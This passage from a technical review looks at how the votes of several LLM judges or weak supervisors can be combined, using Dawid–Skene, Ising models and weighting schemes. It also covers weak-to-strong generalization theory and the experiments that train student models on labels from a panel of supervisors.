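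The measured rates fit this explanation. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Unanimous answers were correct 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. A developer could therefore filter labels by unanimity much more safely for mathematics problems than for these multiple-choice questions.

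### Weighting the same votes differently

Kohli tested whether better methods of combining the judges' votes could close some of the Condorcet gap. One, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without correct labels, and assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the correct label. The others used correct labels to weight judges by their accuracy or by the correlations between their errors.

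| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by error correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

Kohli's upper figure of 11% for established methods comes from Dawid–Skene on AlphaNLI, where it closed 0.8 points of a 7.6-point gap. Correlation-based weights closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, but Kohli considers them unstable because they lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI.

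MNLI was a weak test of weighting judges by accuracy. The judges' accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so their weights were nearly equal. The four best judges had a combined weight of 2.78 and the other five had 3.30, so no four judges could outvote the other five. Weights this similar can only break ties, and about 1% of items were tied. Log-odds weights, which are best for independent voters, would hardly have changed this, because they give the four best judges almost exactly the same total as the other five.

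The gap is also a demanding standard for a combining rule because it is measured against hypothetical votes that contain more information than the real ones. No rule can recover information that the real votes lack. A fairer standard would be the accuracy of the best possible rule for the real votes, which Kohli did not estimate.

### Modelling the dependence between judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, obtained much larger improvements by changing only the combiner. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, gives a probability to every pattern of votes. Let xⱼ be 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 if it votes "no". When the correct label is y,

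P(votes | y) ∝ exp( Σ hⱼxⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖxⱼxₖ ),

where the second sum covers every pair of judges. The number hⱼ describes how readily judge j says "yes". Wⱼₖ describes how strongly the "yes" votes of judges j and k go together. Both can depend on the correct label. Dividing the probability under "yes" by the probability under "no" and taking logarithms gives the log-odds that "yes" is correct:

constant + Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ bⱼₖxⱼxₖ.

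Here aⱼ and bⱼₖ are the differences in hⱼ and Wⱼₖ between the two labels. If pairs of judges are equally dependent under both labels, every bⱼₖ is zero and the best rule is again a weighted vote. Its weights and threshold generally differ from those a developer would calculate by assuming independence.

If the dependence varies with the label, weighted voting may not be good enough, whatever the weights. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, even when every judge is better than chance, a rule that assumes independence can keep making mistakes on a fixed share of items as the panel grows, while the error of the best rule falls to zero.

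For example, suppose half of all items have the correct label "no", and each judge independently votes "yes" on 30% of them. On items whose correct label is "yes", the judges' votes are correlated. On 70% of these items, 95% of the judges vote "yes", and on the other 30%, only 5% do. Each judge is then right on 70% of "no" items and 68% of "yes" items. In a very large panel, the share of "yes" votes is close to 30% if the correct label is "no", and close to either 95% or 5% if it is "yes". Majority voting gets 85% of items right, because it misses the "yes" items on which most judges are wrong. A rule that answers "no" only when the share is near 30% gets almost every item right. It treats a nearly unanimous "no" as evidence for "yes", which no weighted vote with positive weights would do.

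The effective number of votes measures only the variance of an average, so it does not limit how much information another way of combining the votes could extract. The calculation therefore does not fully support Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent vote from about 2.2 effective ones.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their models with ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was factually correct. All the methods learned from unlabelled votes.

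| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same dependence for both labels | Ising model, dependence varies with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The Ising models beat the weighted vote by 6 to 10 points. Letting the dependence vary with the label, which is the effect in the theorem, added only about one point on two tasks and nothing on the third. Most of the gain came from the simpler model, whose best rule is still a weighted vote.

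A likely explanation is that the two approaches learn different weights from the same unlabelled votes. A method that assumes independence treats frequent agreement as a sign of accuracy, so judges that share many mistakes can get high weights. An Ising model can attribute some of that agreement to dependence between judges. The vote threshold probably matters too. About half of the summaries were correct, so a majority vote with 56.1% accuracy was little better than always giving the same answer. Most of the judges must have leaned strongly towards one label. A developer with a small labelled sample could correct such a bias by changing the number of votes needed for a "yes", without modelling dependence.

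These results conflict less with Kohli's than they appear to. Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting both ignore dependence, so their failure on Kohli's data is not evidence against methods that model it. Kohli's one method that used correlations beat majority voting on three of four tasks. Balasubramanian and colleagues also report large gains over majority voting, but they do not give the accuracy of the best single judge. On three of Kohli's four tasks, a combiner would have to beat the majority by 2.5 to 6.5 points just to match the best single judge. Testing an Ising model on Kohli's votes, or reporting the best judge's accuracy on Balasubramanian and colleagues' three tasks, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

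Information about dependence can also help a developer choose judges. Li and colleagues tried every panel of five or seven from their 32 judges, on the three inference datasets and on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The five or seven most accurate judges never formed the most accurate panel. Replacing at most two of them raised the panel's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, and the replacements ranked 11th or lower in individual accuracy. The strongest judges made many of the same mistakes, so a weaker judge with different errors helped the vote more. Li and colleagues compared thousands of panels and tested them on the same items they used to choose among them, so the gains on new items would probably be smaller.

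## What a student model learns from combined labels

A student model learns a general rule from many labelled examples, and this already cancels some of its supervisor's mistakes. A panel of supervisors improves the student only if it removes mistakes that training would not have cancelled.

### Random errors and learnable errors

A student can learn correct answers from labels that contain random mistakes. Suppose a supervisor mislabels a random 30% of items. Among items that look alike to the student and have the same correct answer, about 70% carry the right label. Given enough examples, a student that learns the most common label for each kind of item will get them all right. A majority vote of three such supervisors with independent errors would mislabel 21.6% of items, but the student would learn the same rule.

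A student model can learn a supervisor's mistakes when they follow a recognisable pattern. If a supervisor approves every long answer, the student is trained on long wrong answers marked as right and learns to approve them too, more reliably as the number of examples grows.

In the next table, each supervisor mislabels every item of one recognisable kind (a tenth of the data) and a random fifth of the rest. The students have enough examples to learn the most common label for each kind of item.

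| Source of labels | Accuracy of labels | Accuracy of student |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 72.0% | 90% |
| Three supervisors that all mislabel the same kind | 80.6% | 90% |
| Three supervisors that each mislabel a different kind | 81.9% | 100% |

If all three supervisors mislabel the same kind of item, voting corrects only errors that the student would have overcome anyway. If each mislabels a different kind, then on the items one supervisor always gets wrong, the other two are both right 64% of the time, so the majority label is usually right and the student learns the right answer. The two panels' labels are almost equally accurate, so label accuracy can't be used to tell which panel has the better student.

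The developer could also give each item to one of the three supervisors, chosen at random. When each supervisor mislabels a different kind of item, 53% of the labels on those items are right, so a student with enough examples still learns the right answer. But 53% is so close to half that the student needs about 19 times as many items of that kind as it would with majority labels. Majority voting uses three labels per item, so it needs about a sixth as many labels in total as random assignment.

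Averaging scores has no such advantage over labelling more items if the errors are pure noise. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives a formula for linear models, which predict a weighted sum of an item's features. If a model has d normally distributed features and learns from n examples whose labels contain noise of variance σ², the noise adds

σ²d / (n − d − 1)

to its expected squared error. With 100 features and 10,000 examples, that is 1.0% of σ². Averaging the scores of three supervisors with independent noise reduces it to 0.34%. One supervisor that labels 30,000 different items achieves 0.33% for the same number of labels.

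These calculations apply to a student that cannot memorise individual labels. A large model that sees the same examples many times can memorise their labels, in which case random errors do more damage and a panel helps more.

### Misfit and gain

The misfit is the average squared difference between a trained student's predictions and its supervisor's labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions,

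student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The student's squared error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 1.

To see why, write t for the correct score, w for the supervisor's and s for the student's, and E for the average over items. Splitting the supervisor's error at the student's prediction gives

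E(w − t)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − t)² + 2E(w − s)(s − t).

The inequality follows if the last term is not negative. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student has found the closest fit to the supervisor's labels within a convex set of functions, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of any two of its members. They also assume that the set contains the correct function t. If s moves slightly towards t, it therefore stays within the set, so it can't get closer to w. This means E(w − s)(t − s) must be zero or negative, which makes the last term zero or positive.

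The set is convex when fine-tuning changes only a network's last linear layer. Charikar and colleagues prove a similar inequality for a student that has only a finite sample or cannot represent t exactly. It has extra error terms, which shrink as the sample grows and as the student can approximate t more closely.

A supervisor with worse labels may also have a larger misfit, so a large misfit alone is not a reason to choose a supervisor. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. The developer can measure the misfit by training the student, but needs trusted labels to measure the supervisor's error.

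Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to other losses, including cross-entropy. Convexity usually fails for practical classifiers, so they also considered students that are weighted averages of k models. These satisfy a similar inequality with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

### Bias and variance in the student

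Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed both the convexity assumption and the assumption that the student can represent the correct function. They average over the randomness of training as well as over items. Chance plays a part in training, so many different supervisors could have led to the same student. Let w̄ be the average prediction of those supervisors. For squared error, the last term of the equation above becomes

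2E(w̄ − s)(s − t),

which is zero if the student's predictions match w̄. The student's expected gain is then exactly the expected misfit.

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly also meets this condition, but its misfit is zero, so it gains nothing. To gain, the student must match the average supervisor but differ from the one that taught it. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in an example of ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. As the student grows, it approaches w̄, while the misfit settles at a value above zero.

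A developer usually can't compute w̄, so Xu and colleagues suggest using an ensemble of supervisors instead. But their equation implies that some ensembles are unnecessary. A student that already matches w̄ has dropped the errors that vary from one possible supervisor to another. Averaging the labels of several retrained copies of one supervisor mostly removes those same errors, so that student would gain more from supervisors with different biases.

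Xu and colleagues' analysis for cross-entropy favours students that make confident predictions. This may help explain why students often do better with a confidence term, an added loss that reinforces their own confident predictions.

### How a linear student filters a panel's errors

Li and Cai extended the theory to several supervisors. Suppose the supervisors' weights add up to 1 and their combined label for each item is f + e, where f is the correct score and e is the combined error. A linear student can represent only some patterns in the scores. Pf and Pe are the parts of f and e that it can represent, and Qf and Qe are the parts that it can't.

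With unlimited examples and squared loss, the student learns the representable part of whatever the labels contain, which is Pf + Pe. Its error is this prediction minus f, or Pe − Qf. The two parts are uncorrelated across items, in the sense that their average product is zero, so the average squared error is

E(Qf)² + E(Pe)².

The term E(Qf)² is the error that remains even with correct labels, and E(Pe)² is the error that the student learns from the labels. The student's error does not include Qe, the part of the supervisors' errors that the student cannot represent. The labels' error does include it and equals E(Pe)² + E(Qe)², so the student has a lower error than its labels if and only if E(Qe)² is greater than E(Qf)².

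This explains why equally accurate labels led to a student error of 3 or 6 in the earlier example. Li and Cai's example has two supervisors with squared errors of 8 and 2, and their errors are uncorrelated. Each student can represent one supervisor's error pattern but not the other's, and would have an error of 2 if it learned from correct labels. The last two columns extend the example to combined labels.

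| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B | Mean of A and B | Labels averaged equally | Labels weighted 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the labels | 8 | 2 | **5** | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Student that filters out A's error | 2 | 4 | **3** | 2.5 | 3.28 |
| Student that filters out B's error | 10 | 2 | **6** | 4 | 2.32 |

Bates and Granger's formula gives A a weight of 0.2 and the other supervisor 0.8, which makes the combined labels as accurate as possible. But a student that filters out A's error does worse with those weights than with equal ones, and it would do best with A alone, even though A's labels are by far the least accurate. The formula gives A a low weight because of errors that this student filters out.

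Li and Cai prove that the student's avoidable error can be arbitrarily many times larger with the weights that are best for the labels than with the weights that are best for the student. But if the weights are not negative, the absolute increase in error can't exceed the largest error the student would inherit from any single supervisor.

Choosing the panel with the largest gain would also be a mistake, because a large gain may only mean that the labels were bad to begin with. Charikar and colleagues wondered whether an ensemble could produce a gain close to the sum of its members' individual misfits. For a linear student that projects its labels in this way, Li and Cai show that no weighted average of supervisors produces a larger gain over its own labels than the best single supervisor does. In the table's second row, the student gains 6 over supervisor A's labels and nothing over the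 equally weighted average of the supervisors' labels.

Many training methods also shrink the student's predictions towards zero, for example by penalising large weights or stopping early. Wrong labels can then produce a more accurate student than correct ones. Suppose that the correct score is 1 and the student always predicts half the value of its label. It predicts 0.5 if the label is correct, but 1 if a supervisor wrongly gives a label of 2. The accuracy of a student trained on correct labels is therefore not always an upper limit for students trained on other labels.

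### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the weights

A developer needs correct answers to find the best weights for the student, just as for the labels. In an example from Li and Cai, even unlimited unlabelled data doesn't determine the best weights. Every item has three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Supervisor A gives the score 2u + z + v and supervisor B gives −2u + z − v. The student can use only u and z. The correct score is either ½u + v or its negative.

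| | Correct score is ½u + v | Correct score is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Error of A's labels | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of A's student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Error of B's labels | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of B's student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on A for the student | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The items, the supervisors' scores and the students' predictions are the same in both columns, but A's student is worse than A in one case and better in the other. The student's error is 2 with the best weights and 3 with the weights that suit the opposite case. Equal weights give 2.25 in both cases, a loss of 0.25 relative to the best weights, and Li and Cai prove that no method without trusted labels can guarantee a smaller average loss.

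The one missing number is the average product of the correct score and u, which is ½ in one case and −½ in the other. If the developer multiplies each trusted score by u and averages the results over 25 random items, the average has the right sign more than 99% of the time.

In general, a linear student that learns from a weighted average of labels makes the same predictions as the weighted average of students that learned from each supervisor separately. The developer can therefore train one student per supervisor and use trusted labels to choose the weights for their predictions. With m supervisors, at most m − 1 numbers are missing, however many features the student has. If the expected squared trusted score is never above v, the expected loss from estimating the weights with n trusted labels is at most

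v(m − 1)/n.

With five supervisors, v = 1 and 200 trusted labels, this is 0.02. The labels have to come from the same mix of items the developer will use the student on, and a small random sample may miss rare kinds of item.

With enough trusted labels, a developer can train the student on them directly and ignore the weak supervisors. Li and Cai find that weak supervisors are worth using when some weighted combination of them comes close to the truth and trusted labels are few relative to the complexity of the task.

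These results cover only squared loss and linear students. With full fine-tuning of a language model, training on a mixture of labels is no longer the same as mixing separately trained students. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic. In one of them, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. Nobody has measured how often the errors of real language models resemble the structured case.

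### Supervisors that differ from the student

The best evidence from language models comes from Goel and colleagues, who asked whether a student gains more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. They paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Before training, they measured each pair's similarity with CAPA, their chance-adjusted measure of agreement.

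The correlation between similarity and the student's gain was −0.85, so students tended to gain more from supervisors that were less like them. Much of this correlation probably reflects accuracy, because a supervisor that is far more accurate than the untrained student is likely to be both less similar and more useful. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which means similarity accounts for about an eighth of the variation in gain that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

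| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Items that the supervisor or the correctly trained student got right | 89.2% |

Goel and colleagues also divided the test items by which models answered them correctly. Where the supervisor was wrong and the student trained on correct labels was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. Where the supervisor was right and the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to knowledge that the student acquired from its supervisor. Some of them may be due to ordinary variation between training runs, because a second student trained on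 correct labels would also get some of those items right.

Each student had only one supervisor, and Goel and colleagues stress that these results are correlations. The results still suggest that how much each supervisor differs from the student may matter, as well as how much the supervisors differ from one another. A panel's own error correlations don't measure the difference from the student.

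### Boosted supervisors

In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) built their panels by boosting, which trains models one after another and makes each concentrate on what the earlier ones got wrong. They applied boosting to tokens, the pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. Each panel had at most five versions of one small model. To write an answer, the panel averaged its members' probabilities for each token, with larger weights for members that had made fewer errors on labelled data.

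The supervisors in the main experiment were versions of Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B. The supervisors learned from half of each dataset and labelled the other half. The student then trained on both halves, with correct labels for the first.

| | ARC, science exams | QuaRTz, cause and effect | Math-MC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single supervisor | 54.02% | 81.25% | 61.74% |
| Boosted panel | 57.04% | 85.20% | 64.00% |
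| Student of the single supervisor | 56.74% | 84.95% | 62.90% |
| Student of the panel | 58.70% | 88.10% | 65.00% |
| **Student's improvement** | **2.0 points** | **3.2** | **2.1** |
| Student trained on the correctly labelled half only | 56.04% | 83.47% | 62.90% |

The single supervisor's labels added at most 1.5 points to what the student learned from the correct labels, while the panel's added between 2.1 and 4.6. But the panel was 2.3 to 4.0 points more accurate than the single supervisor, so greater accuracy alone could explain the students' improvement. The main results have no margins of error. The panel also used several times as much computation per label, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether the single supervisor could have caught up by labelling more items.

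Combining several models did not by itself improve accuracy much. When Agrawal and colleagues gave five models equal weights, the 3B panel was less accurate than the single supervisor on all three datasets, by 1.3 to 5.4 points. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B panel was at most one point better.

A further experiment on QuaRTz hints that label accuracy is not the whole explanation. Agrawal and colleagues tested 15 pairings of small Pythia models, with supervisors that learned from easy questions and labelled hard ones. Many of the supervisors were barely better than guessing, but those in six pairings were clearly better. In all six, the boosted panel's labels on the student's training items were 0.6 to 1.6 points less accurate than the single supervisor's. But in five of the six, the panel's student was 0.5 to 1.4 points more accurate than the single supervisor's student.

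We would expect this if boosting replaced learnable mistakes with scattered ones, but the evidence is weak. No single improvement was larger than two standard errors, and several pairings shared a supervisor. The opposite also happened on hard questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, where boosting made the supervisors more accurate but the students in the smallest and largest pairings did not improve.

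### Different supervisors for one student

Cui and colleagues used five supervisors with different origins, so their study is a better test of diversity. They tried adding the losses, and they also tried FlyingSquid, which estimates the supervisors' accuracies and correlations without correct answers and gives the student a single probability for each item. Their Bayesian method treats the five labels as a small sample of a wider range of opinions, so the student also learns how uncertain the label probabilities are.

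| Student's accuracy on SciQ | Without the confidence term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five single-supervisor students | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| Best single-supervisor student | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Five supervisors, losses added | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five supervisors, FlyingSquid | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian method | 83.1% | 86.6% |

With ordinary training, all three ways of using the panel produced students that merely matched the best single-supervisor student. They outperformed it only when training included the confidence term. The choice of training method therefore mattered at least as much as the number of supervisors.

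The Bayesian method gave a similar result on a second dataset, CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension. With three supervisors and the confidence term, its student scored 76.0%, compared with 73.1% for the best single-supervisor student and 70.6% for FlyingSquid. Without the confidence term, it scored 69.4%, about the same as adding the losses. The comparison doesn't include a student that learned from one supervisor with the Bayesian loss, so some of the improvement may come from the loss rather than from using three supervisors.

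Cui and colleagues report that their supervisors agreed on about 75% of SciQ items, and conclude that the supervisors complement each other well. But the supervisors were correct on about 71% of items, so they would have agreed on 59% even if their errors had been independent. Agreement of 75% implies an error correlation of about 0.39, so five supervisors provide roughly two effective votes.

One weak member can also undo the benefit, depending on the combiner. Cui and colleagues trained students to pick out details such as times and names from spoken requests. In one method, the supervisors proposed answers and then jointly scored them. The student scored 0.711 on a scale from 0 to 1 with four supervisors, but 0.671 when TinyLlama was added as a fifth. When TinyLlama could propose answers but not score them, the student reached 0.706. Summing the losses from all five supervisors instead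 gave 0.716, so the weak member did much less harm with that method.

Neither study separates the effect of diversity from the effects of accuracy and computation. Cui and colleagues don't report how accurate the panel's combined labels were, and Agrawal and colleagues compared panels with less accurate single supervisors. A cleaner test would train the same student on two equally large and equally accurate sets of labels, one from a single supervisor and one from a panel whose members make different learnable mistakes. It would also be useful to test a single supervisor that labels more items using as much computation as the panel.
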